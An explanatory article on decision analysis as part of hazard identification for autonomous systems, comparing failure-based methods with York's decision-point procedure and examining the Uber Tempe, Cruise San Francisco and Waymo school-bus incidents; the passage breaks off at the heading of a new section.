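# Decision analysis in hazard identification for autonomous systems

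## What a decision is and why failure analysis can miss it

In the safety engineering of autonomous systems, decision analysis is the study of the choices a machine will have to make and the harm each choice could lead to. Engineers do this before the machine goes into service, as part of hazard identification. A delivery robot that meets an object in a corridor can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. An insulin pump can raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone. A choice can hurt someone even when every sensor and motor is working. The term has an older use in management, for a discipline that helps people make their own choices under uncertainty, but here it refers only to the safety analysis of a machine's choices.

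*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "hazard" to mean a source of harm, which in this literature mostly means physical injury to people. If a wheeled robot slides on a wet floor and breaks someone's wrist, the wet floor is the hazard and the broken wrist is the harm. Hazard identification is the stage of safety work in which engineers list the ways a system could lead to harm, before they settle causes and remedies. All later stages depend on this list, because engineers write requirements and plan tests only for the hazards on it.

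*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of York, explains how to argue, with evidence, that an autonomous system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. Deciding here means only selecting one of the available actions, and does not imply a mind. Burton and colleagues see autonomy as a spectrum, from machines that advise a person who then acts to machines that take over both the decision and the action. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) adds that the newer systems work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, towards goals that nobody has fully specified. For example, a machine told to drive from York to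 London has to fill in the details on the way, as a person would.

### Where the established methods look for danger

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) assumes that danger begins in a component that does its job badly or not at all. The analyst lists the components of a design, writes down the ways each could fail (a valve sticks shut, a camera returns a blank image) and follows each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. Ericson (1999) calls it a bottom-up, single-thread analysis, meaning that it starts from the parts and follows one failure at a time. Hawkins and colleagues place it late in design, once engineers know the properties of the components they will use. FMEA would suit one of their examples of a hazardous failure, in which a passenger shuttle may drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work badly in strong sunlight at a low angle.

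Fault tree analysis runs the other way. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual prepared for NASA, describe how the analyst names one undesired event, the top event, and steps backward to the combinations of faults that would bring it about. Logic gates join the faults. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate any one of them. Suppose the top event D occurs when fault A coincides with either fault B or fault C. In Boolean notation

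D = A · (B + C),

with the dot for "and" and the plus sign for "or". Multiplying out gives two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, which are the smallest combinations of faults that suffice for D. If the faults are independent and rare, the probability of D is roughly P(A)P(B) + P(A)P(C).

The faults in a tree may include software errors and human errors as well as broken hardware. But a tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and only those the analyst judges realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts needed just three trees for the Minuteman missile, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor. Someone had to identify those three events before the trees could be built. Ericson accordingly lists it as a misconception that fault tree analysis is a hazard analysis, and classes it as root-cause analysis. Analysts who use the method assume that they can already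 name the dangerous event and that faults lie behind it.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines works through a design under a study leader. The method began in the process industries, and its international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The leader applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part of the design. The team asks what departure from the design intent each word could stand for, what might cause it and what would follow. For a pipe, "more" could mean too much flow. For a perception component, Hawkins and colleagues suggest, it could mean detecting several objects where there is only one. HAZOP doesn't strictly need a broken part, so it is the best suited of these methods to finding bad decisions. But because it looks for departures from the design intent, a team can go through every guide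 word and still miss a case where the intended behaviour is itself unsafe in a situation nobody pictured.

There are good reasons to organise safety work around failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues observe that people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. Engineers may disagree about whether an aircraft with a disappointing range is a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure. Failures also tend to be discrete events, such as "valve does not open", which are easy to include in a model.

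*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) points out that a decision which is unsafe in one state of the environment might be safe in another. For example, "continue at the present speed" is correct in an empty corridor and dangerous with a person in the way. So an analyst cannot list the failure modes of a decision as they would those of a valve. The analyst has to pair each action with a situation, and the situations come from outside the design. A fault tree can include "robot continues towards person" as a basic event, but the hard part is listing the choices and situations from which to pick that event, and the tree doesn't supply that list.

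This criticism does not apply to all safety engineering. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for example, treats accidents as failures of control, so it does not need to start from a broken part.

### The line between understanding and deciding

Finding the decisions a machine makes requires separating them from everything else it does. The York papers do this with a sense-understand-decide-act model, which McDermid and colleagues describe most fully. The system first senses its environment, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It then understands the readings by turning them into a more abstract description, such as an altitude calculated from pressure and corrected for air temperature and weather. The sensed and derived properties together form a world model. The system decides on a course of action based on the world model and its own purpose, and then it acts. The action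 may change the surroundings, as when a picking robot removes a ripe raspberry. The system senses the change, and the cycle starts again.

For hazard identification, the most important boundary is between the second task, understanding, and the third, deciding. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with two examples. Detecting a static object is part of a mobile robot's understanding task, while choosing whether to slow down or change course is a decision. Likewise, a medical device classifies a patient's vital signs as part of understanding, then decides whether to increase the medication. They add that deciding not to increase it could also cause harm by delaying treatment. The options therefore include leaving things as they are, which an analyst will miss by listing only the commands a machine might issue.

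AI Clinician, a system Burton and colleagues examine that advises on the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, shows the same boundary. It uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, which is understanding on the York definition. It then recommends levels of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each has a five-point scale, which gives 25 possible recommendations. The lowest point on each scale is zero, so giving none of a treatment is an option just like the other four.

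Hawkins and colleagues concede that understanding and deciding can be difficult to tell apart. A single trained neural network may do both, with no internal boundary between them, in which case the analyst draws the line for convenience. They still maintain that the decision ultimately determines whether the outcome is safe, even where a wrong understanding contributed to it. This seems right as a rule about where to start looking, but it is less convincing as an account of causes. If a robot never detected the child in front of it, its decision may have been sensible given its world model, which showed an empty corridor.

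McDermid and colleagues address this with two analyses. In one, they look for errors in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions. In the other, they look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect, such as a robot driving on at full speed after correctly detecting and classifying a person. An inspection of the robot's sensors would find no fault.

### Why an unsafe outcome needs no broken part

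The argument for analysing decisions in their own right begins with conventional software. When a controller shuts a valve at a certain pressure, it carries out a decision that an engineer made at design time and wrote down as a rule. Osborne and colleagues describe the decisions of conventional software this way. Human operators made the remaining decisions, and human-factors specialists addressed their safety through procedures, training and supervision.

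Operators also handled surprises, a task that rarely appeared in specifications. A driver who has never seen a mattress in the fast lane will usually respond sensibly to one. Osborne and colleagues argued in 2022 that this ability to generalise is often crucial to keeping a system safe, and that machine intelligence is typically too narrow to replace it. Machines have improved a good deal since then. But however capable the machine is, once the operator has gone, avoiding an accident when something unexpected happens depends on the machine's own selection, so somebody has to examine that selection in advance.

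No one can completely describe the environment in which an autonomous system operates. The result is what Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification actually covers. They trace it to three root causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the same properties in the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. City traffic is a good example of the first cause. Road users vary widely in size, speed and ability, and traffic changes over time as new forms of transport arrive and people adjust how they behave around automated vehicles.

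If all this holds, harm can occur even when every component works as designed. AI Clinician, for example, works only from the electronic record, which doesn't capture all the fluid a patient loses. Burton and colleagues point out that it may therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see already had too much. That recommendation would be wrong for the patient even though no reading was false and no code had crashed. Finding the problem beforehand would require asking what the system would recommend in this situation.

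The first step of the argument is a little overstated. Many autonomous systems choose their actions by rules that people wrote, and those rules are as fixed as those in any valve controller. The difference is probably whether anybody thought through the situations in which the rules would apply. An engineer can come close to doing that for a closed plant but not for a street, whether the rules are hand-written or learned.

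The argument is therefore about environments at least as much as autonomy, as its proponents accept. Osborne and colleagues say that classical techniques can reasonably serve for autonomous systems in controlled settings such as automated passenger railways. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and signalling governs traffic, and they credit such systems with good safety records. Developers can achieve some of that control in other settings by restricting a vehicle's use. Burton and colleagues list restrictions to certain stretches of highway, certain weather conditions and mapped city districts, and note that each restriction removes some of the vehicle's intended function.

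If nobody can fully specify the environment, nobody can use decision analysis to list every situation in which a choice might turn out badly. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is not possible to specify every scenario for a place like an urban street. Decision analysis can reduce the number of surprises, but it can't be expected to eliminate them.

### Malfunction and insufficient function

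Road-vehicle standards already make roughly this distinction between hazards. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when equipment malfunctions, such as when a brake controller resets or a steering sensor sticks. Burton and colleagues consider it insufficient for automated vehicles but still necessary, because the hardware has to be reliable and the system has to tolerate faults.

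ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It concerns vehicles that are unsafe even when they have no fault, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. McDermid and colleagues describe the standard as concerned with showing that nominal behaviour is safe. In 2019, Burton and colleagues objected that work on SOTIF concentrated on driver assistance and left out highly automated driving.

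The difference is easiest to see in perception. Burton and colleagues imagine an image classifier that gives an 83 per cent probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign. If a damaged memory chip caused the jump, that is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. If the network produces the jump without any fault, the function itself is insufficient.

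The same distinction applies to decisions. A corrupted command that makes a car accelerate is a malfunction, whereas a planner that follows its design and pulls out into a gap too small for the wet road has an insufficiency. Most of the problems sought in decision analysis are insufficiencies, which the standards for cars have recognised since 2022. However, McDermid and colleagues remark that the standards in this area generally set goals and identify assessment methods only in broad terms. Engineers therefore still need a way to find the decisions that could be insufficient.

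### Is a bad decision just another fault?

A sceptical safety engineer could accept nearly all of this and still see nothing new in it. If a planner pulls out into too small a gap, the engineer would say, either the software is faulty or it correctly implements a faulty specification. The industry has long used requirements reviews, software assurance and testing to deal with both problems. Fault trees can include software errors, and HAZOP teams have encountered badly conceived designs before.

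The objection is strong. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that matching a specification to what people intend is a general problem of complex systems, which engineers already tackle with systematic reviews and field tests. Hawkins and colleagues still use HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees to search a design for hazardous failures, and ask only that analysts look specifically for deviations in understanding and decision-making. Both groups advocate decision analysis, but their work is evidence against any claim that autonomy has made the older methods obsolete.

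McDermid and colleagues write that autonomy does not undermine established safety processes, but that engineers must supplement those processes where they fall short. Engineers would still search for single points of failure, for example, but they would also search for undesirable decisions, because the machine now makes choices that people used to make with a far better understanding of the context.

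The sceptic can call any bad decision a specification fault once it has happened, but the label does not help a reviewer find it beforehand. To do that, the reviewer has to notice that the specification omits or mishandles a particular choice in a particular situation. Checking the specification against itself will not reveal this, so the reviewer needs an independent way to generate the situations and choices. Whether the result is then called a specification fault or a hazardous decision matters very little. If an existing process already generates the situations and choices systematically, the sceptic is right that the supplement is redundant there.

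How often existing processes do so is an empirical question, and the works cited here mostly argue from principle. McDermid is an author of all four works that make the case for decisions, and most of his co-authors are colleagues at York, where the proposed supplements come from. The agreement among these works should therefore count for less than four independent endorsements. Investigations of accidents on public roads offer a harder test.

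In practice, engineers carry out both kinds of analysis. Hawkins and colleagues confine their guidance to hazardous scenarios that come from autonomous technology, and assume that engineers consider the same machine's conventional hazards concurrently. McDermid and colleagues would put both kinds of hazard into a single safety case, the structured argument that supports a decision to deploy. A conventional failure, such as loss of communications or propulsion, can also require the machine to make a decision. On a vessel with no crew, nobody aboard can manage the failure, so the machine has to choose what to do next.

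## Three road cases that turned on the vehicle's decision

Accident investigators seldom write about decisions in the sense used here, but they often publish enough timing data to reconstruct one. The reconstruction identifies the decision point, the step at which the vehicle had to choose between actions, and compares the real state (the actual road conditions at that moment) with the belief state (the software's estimate of them). Investigators had the vehicles' logs for a fatal crash in Tempe and a serious injury in San Francisco. Less information is public about Waymo's robotaxis driving past stopped school buses, so the conclusions about that case have to be more tentative.

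### Tempe, March 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed, but the road was dry and lit, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman first, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later classifications.

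| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
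| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alarm sounds, car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough, from about 350 feet away, but wrongly predicted where she was going. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previously tracked positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object was given no goal and treated as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history. It therefore treated the woman as a series of new objects,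 each either stationary or travelling along the road, when she was in fact walking across it.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would have helped only to a limited extent. The software did not assign an explicit goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

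For roughly the first four seconds, the car could carry on at about 45 mph, slow down or move over. In the real state, a person was walking towards its lane, but in the belief state, something was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The car carried on, which was reasonable given that belief. In the terms of McDermid and colleagues, an error in the world model led to a hazardous decision. Another option was to slow down simply because the car's classification of the object kept changing, but nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that the design had a rule for this.

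A second decision point came 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had detected an object squarely in the car's path, which it mislabeled as a bicycle, and had correctly determined that a collision was imminent. The car waited, although it could have braked or sounded an alarm.

Uber had built this wait into the system and called it action suppression. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no warning when that second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to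 those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the design ruled out hard braking that would only soften an impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms. An experimental system will sometimes detect obstacles that aren't there, and braking hard for them is dangerous too, especially for drivers behind the car. The investigators accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, but they objected more strongly to combining it with the rule against braking to soften a crash.

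The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 metres to go. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *s* slows from speed *u* to speed *v*, where

v² = u² − 2as.

Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have hit the woman at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph, instead of 39 mph. But the jerk limit would have delayed braking that hard by about a second, so even without the wait the car would probably still have hit her at over 30 mph. Most of the lost braking therefore came from the wait and the braking limits together. The car was capable of braking harder than 7 m/s². Tempe police put its average braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, which would stop it from its initial speed in about 21 metres if the brakes took hold at once.

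After the crash, Uber removed the wait, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms. That is encouraging but doesn't prove the original worry was groundless, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

The wait was hazardous even though the software had correctly predicted the collision. Waiting was safe only if the operator was watching the road, and she wasn't. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. In the last three minutes or so before the crash, she looked down 23 times, the last time from about six seconds to about one second before impact.

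The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module couldn't rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to step clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

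The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one in the autumn of 2017, and it had no dedicated safety manager. Classifying the Tempe crash as human error is defensible, but the operator was there to catch the car's bad decisions, and the car would still have made them if she had been attentive.

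### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the two documents and examined the safety engineering, which was outside the scope of both.

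The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Cruise car was traveling at 19.1 mph when it began to brake and steer, a quarter of a second before impact, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again with the woman underneath. A wheel began to spin as her body resisted the movement. The mismatch in wheel rotation put the system into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact, which cut the manoeuvre short. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after impact, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

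The most important decision here came at the first stop, where the car could stay where it was, pull over to the outermost lane or wait for advice from Cruise's remote assistance staff. In the real state, a woman lay under the car, which was already in the outermost lane. The car's belief state was a side collision with nobody underneath and a lane still available to pull over to. The car pulled over, as its designers intended after a side collision.

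Exponent's analysis for Cruise identifies the mistaken finding of a side collision as the root cause of this movement. A different finding would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed put. The collision detector relied on a track that didn't match the woman's position. Koopman adds that the car's bodywork largely hid her from the lidar at such close range. Cruise's summary of the findings also reports a map error that kept the system from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. The company considers this error a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

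Classification mattered much less than it had in Tempe. Cruise's post-collision rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the software's intermittent classification of the woman did not contribute to the dragging. The software lacked her location. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

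According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. He reads this as an example of functional insufficiency, the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses. However, Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes the recall as one for a defect, because the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary. Exponent's finding and NHTSA's description are consistent if the software carried out a rule that was itself unsafe in this situation.

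The rule was meant to keep a stationary car from blocking traffic. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a vehicle should reach when something has gone wrong. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers towards clearing the road quickly. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until the positions of all vulnerable road users are unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, Koopman (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

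Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports him on this point. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is a modest standard because it only requires the driver to notice that they don't know where the woman is.

Whether the car should have avoided hitting her in the first place is more debatable. Exponent concludes that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car could physically have stopped in time. Both rely on the same figure. To avoid contact completely, the system had to request braking by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It had to either respond instantly or anticipate the danger in the two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The software had compared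 the paths of the Nissan and the woman with its own but hadn't accounted for a collision between them.

Koopman also criticises the Cruise car's earlier decision to accelerate from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing in front of it. The software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived, and she was, but he thinks the acceleration may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care near a crosswalk. A slower approach would also have left more margin for unexpected events. The dragging is still the clearer example of a bad decision, because even Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have chosen differently.

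Some of the causes lay outside the software. The Nissan's driver began the sequence, and Cruise had chosen to operate without a safety driver, who could probably have prevented the dragging. Cruise's later failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging played no part in the injury, but it badly damaged the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) connects the episode to the chief executive's resignation and General Motors' eventual closure of the business. The failure to tell regulators also bears on the reliability of the evidence, since Cruise commissioned both investigations. Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible, so the finding of no failures deserves some caution.

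### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals are off. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do so. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, covers the months-long regulatory history.

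NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025. The Austin, Texas, school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In December, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The remedy was a software update, which the company said it had fully deployed by mid-November.

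In another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, the car sent a question about a school bus to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises the car from a distance. The assistant wrongly answered "No".

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA still has to determine what caused them.

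The decision point comes after the car has slowed or stopped for the bus, when it can stay, go or request help. NHTSA describes the original defect as one that could make the car then pass the bus while its signals were on. In these incidents, the car went while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, and at least once while a child was in the road.

The belief state is harder to establish. The cars had probably detected the bus, since they first slowed or stopped. The software may then have misread the bus's signals as off, or it may have read them correctly and applied a rule that let the cars proceed too early. Engineers would need to improve perception in the first case and change the rule in the second. Mistaking one cause for the other may be part of why a fix can fail, although nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether that happened here. The published account gives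 no evidence of a broken sensor or brake.

In the January incident in Austin, the car asked a remote assistant for help and received a false answer. Asking for help seems cautious, and Koopman recommends it for the Cruise car, but the answer can be wrong. An analyst who lists "ask a remote assistant" among the options therefore has to consider what the car will do in that case, and whether a "No" should be enough to release it when its own sensors suggest otherwise. The assistant's mistake is also a cause outside the vehicle's decision, and the way Waymo trains assistants or shows them the scene could be another.

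Waymo replies that no collisions occurred in these incidents and that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses. The absence of collisions matters a good deal, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was safe, because a car that drives past while a child is crossing creates a hazard even if it doesn't hit the child. The comparison with human drivers could be correct, but testing it would require the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

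NHTSA's observation about timing has a similar weakness. More driving near schools, or closer attention from school districts after the publicity, would also raise the number of later incidents. Those incidents are good evidence that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but without a rate we can't tell whether the update reduced it.

### Frequency and foresight

Investigators took up these cases because one woman had died, another had been severely injured, and children were at risk. The cases show that a vehicle's decision can contribute to serious harm, or create the danger of it, even when no component has failed. Because they weren't chosen at random, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

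The available totals are also little help in measuring the share of incidents due to the vehicle's decisions. The NTSB found that Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Unexpected braking by the test car can contribute to such a collision, but the totals don't separate those cases. Cruise's investigators describe the San Francisco crash as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. This gives some indication of how rare such injuries were in its fleet, but not of how many unsafe decisions caused no harm. Measuring the share due to decisions would require classifying the causes of all incidents, including minor ones, by the same scheme.

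A decision point is also easy to find after a crash, but the more important question for hazard identification is whether engineers could have listed the situation beforehand. In Tempe they clearly could have. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that crossed the road. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Traffic law also describes the situation in the Waymo case.

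The San Francisco crash is the difficult case because an analyst couldn't reasonably be expected to think of the Nissan, the throw and the landing in that order. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. But a much plainer entry on the list would have been enough to prevent the dragging, without predicting any of those events: the car has just hit something, the software can't locate it, and the car must either stay put or move.

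## Finding the points where the system must decide

Listing a decision such as "the car has hit something and must stay put or move" helps only if engineers have a procedure for finding it before the crash. Researchers at York have published two similar procedures. Osborne and colleagues' Decision Safety Analysis (DSA) has five steps, and the first two produce a list of decisions. Hawkins and colleagues include the other procedure in the SACE guidance. In both, engineers turn a description of the machine's surroundings and tasks into a diagram that shows where the machine has to find something out, where it has to choose, and what its options are. They don't yet judge whether any of the options is safe.

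### Describing the surroundings and the task

Engineers first decide what the machine will do by itself. SACE gives the example of an office delivery robot that cannot load or unload packages, so a person does. The analysis then leaves out decisions about gripping and lifting, although someone will still lean over the robot at each end of the trip.

The operational domain model comes next. It explicitly describes the environment and conditions in which the system is meant to be safe, and in road transport it is usually called the operational design domain. For an office robot, the model might list corridors, doors, floor surfaces and the people who use the building. It also limits the safety claim, since engineers offer no assurance for conditions outside it.

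The hard part is choosing the level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "wall" is too coarse an entry for a robot that relies on lidar, because lidar may not detect a translucent wall. The model therefore has to include the wall's material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would replace "people" with separate entries for adults and children. But the number of combinations grows quickly with added detail. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at every decision point, not counting the options. SACE has no rule for the right level, and Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to revise the model as later work reveals which differences matter.

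The other input is a set of operating scenarios, which are tasks the system carries out within its domain, each with a defined start and end. A scene, by contrast, is a snapshot, such as a robot in an artificially lit corridor that staff also use. It becomes a scenario when the robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. Osborne and colleagues write their scenarios as use cases, a software engineering format that sets out the normal course of a task, its exceptions, the conditions that must hold beforehand and the people or systems involved.

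### Breaking a scenario into steps

In Activity 5 of SACE, the analyst identifies decision points from scenarios. The analyst first sets where the scenario starts and ends. The start is often the event that triggers the task, and the end is the point at which the system has completed it successfully. Choosing the end point needs care because a task can also end badly. An analyst who ended a driving scenario at the collision would have missed the San Francisco car's most important decision, which came afterward.

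The analyst then lists the steps in between and marks any that are understanding points or decision points. At an understanding point, the system needs a fact about its environment, which the analyst writes as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there an obstacle in the robot's planned path?" At a decision point, the system has to choose between actions, such as keeping its speed or reducing it.

Yes-or-no questions keep the diagram manageable, but a single question can hide errors. Uber's software in Tempe would have answered "yes" to "is there an object ahead?" for more than five seconds, but it wrongly predicted where the object was going. An analyst would have needed a further question, such as whether the object was about to enter the car's lane, to reveal that error.

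Finally, the analyst works out which steps involve interacting with something in the domain model. An office robot may interact with staff, visitors and other robots, a car with different road surfaces and weather, and an insulin pump with doctors, nurses, the patient and other medical devices. Matching steps to the model also helps check both inputs. If the model contains wet floors but no step in any scenario mentions them, either a question is missing or the entry is unnecessary.

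### The delivery robot at York

Osborne and colleagues worked through the procedure on small robots they were developing to carry packages around a university building. The building has three floors of offices, laboratories, meeting rooms and rest areas, with a large goods lift in the centre and a shared atrium where visitors arrive. A building management system controls the climate, lighting, doors and lift, and the robots communicate with it to open doors and ride the lift. A central server called Robot HQ assigns the jobs, but each robot controls its own movement.

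The researchers divided the overall use case, package delivery, into four smaller ones: request robot, load package, travel to destination and unload package. The actors are the sender, the receiver, the building management system and Robot HQ. The preconditions are that a robot is available, the sender and receiver are in places it can reach, and its battery holds enough charge for the job. Most of the danger lies in travelling to the destination, and the researchers identified exception cases for that use case, including the six below.

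| Exception case | Understanding point | Choice if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving object | Is a moving object in the path? | Carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait |
| Static object | Is a static object in the path? | The same four |
| Forbidden zone | Is a forbidden zone on the planned path? | Enter it, take another route, or stop and wait |
| Lift | Does the route require the lift? | Enter, wait for the next one, or give up the trip |
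| Doorway | Does the route pass through a doorway? | Go through, wait, or take another route |
| Blind corner | Is a blind corner on the route? | Carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait |

The questions about the moving object, the forbidden zone and the blind corner come from the researchers' published diagram, and the four options come from their analysis of the blind corner. The remaining entries illustrate how the same procedure would continue.

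The researchers draw all this as an activity diagram, a type of flowchart from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to describe designs. Diamonds mark where the path branches. Those labelled "DP" are decision points, and the others are understanding points. Circles hold the options. In the published part of the diagram for travelling, the robot checks for a moving object, a forbidden zone and a blind corner. If there are none, it continues to the sender and authenticates with them. If there is one, it reaches a decision point, where the path splits into the options, each of which can lead to a successful or a hazardous outcome.

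A blind corner here means any corner the robot can't see around. Walls create permanent ones, and others appear when somebody leaves a bag against the side of a desk and blocks the robot's optical sensors. An analyst working from the floor plan would find only the permanent ones, so the domain model has to include the things people leave around as well as the building.

Osborne and colleagues had considered the sequence diagrams used in HAZOP-UML, an adaptation of HAZOP for robots. These diagrams show the messages that pass between participants in order of time. For example, the sender requests a robot, Robot HQ assigns one, and the building management system opens a door. The researchers found that the diagrams didn't make the robot's decisions explicit and didn't suit a methodical analysis with a defined start and finish. A robot that decides not to slow down at a corner sends no message,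 so that decision may not appear in the diagram. A sequence diagram can include alternative branches, but the analyst has to know about them already.

Osborne and colleagues want every assumption and precondition written into the model, which seems wise, because each one hides decisions. If the model assumes that the battery is sufficient, the diagram needs no branch for a robot that runs low halfway through its trip. But if the robot has less charge than estimated, it will have to choose between stopping in a corridor and heading for a charger, and nobody will have analysed that choice. A reviewer could usefully go through the preconditions and ask what the robot would do if each stopped being true during the trip.

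### Where the options come from

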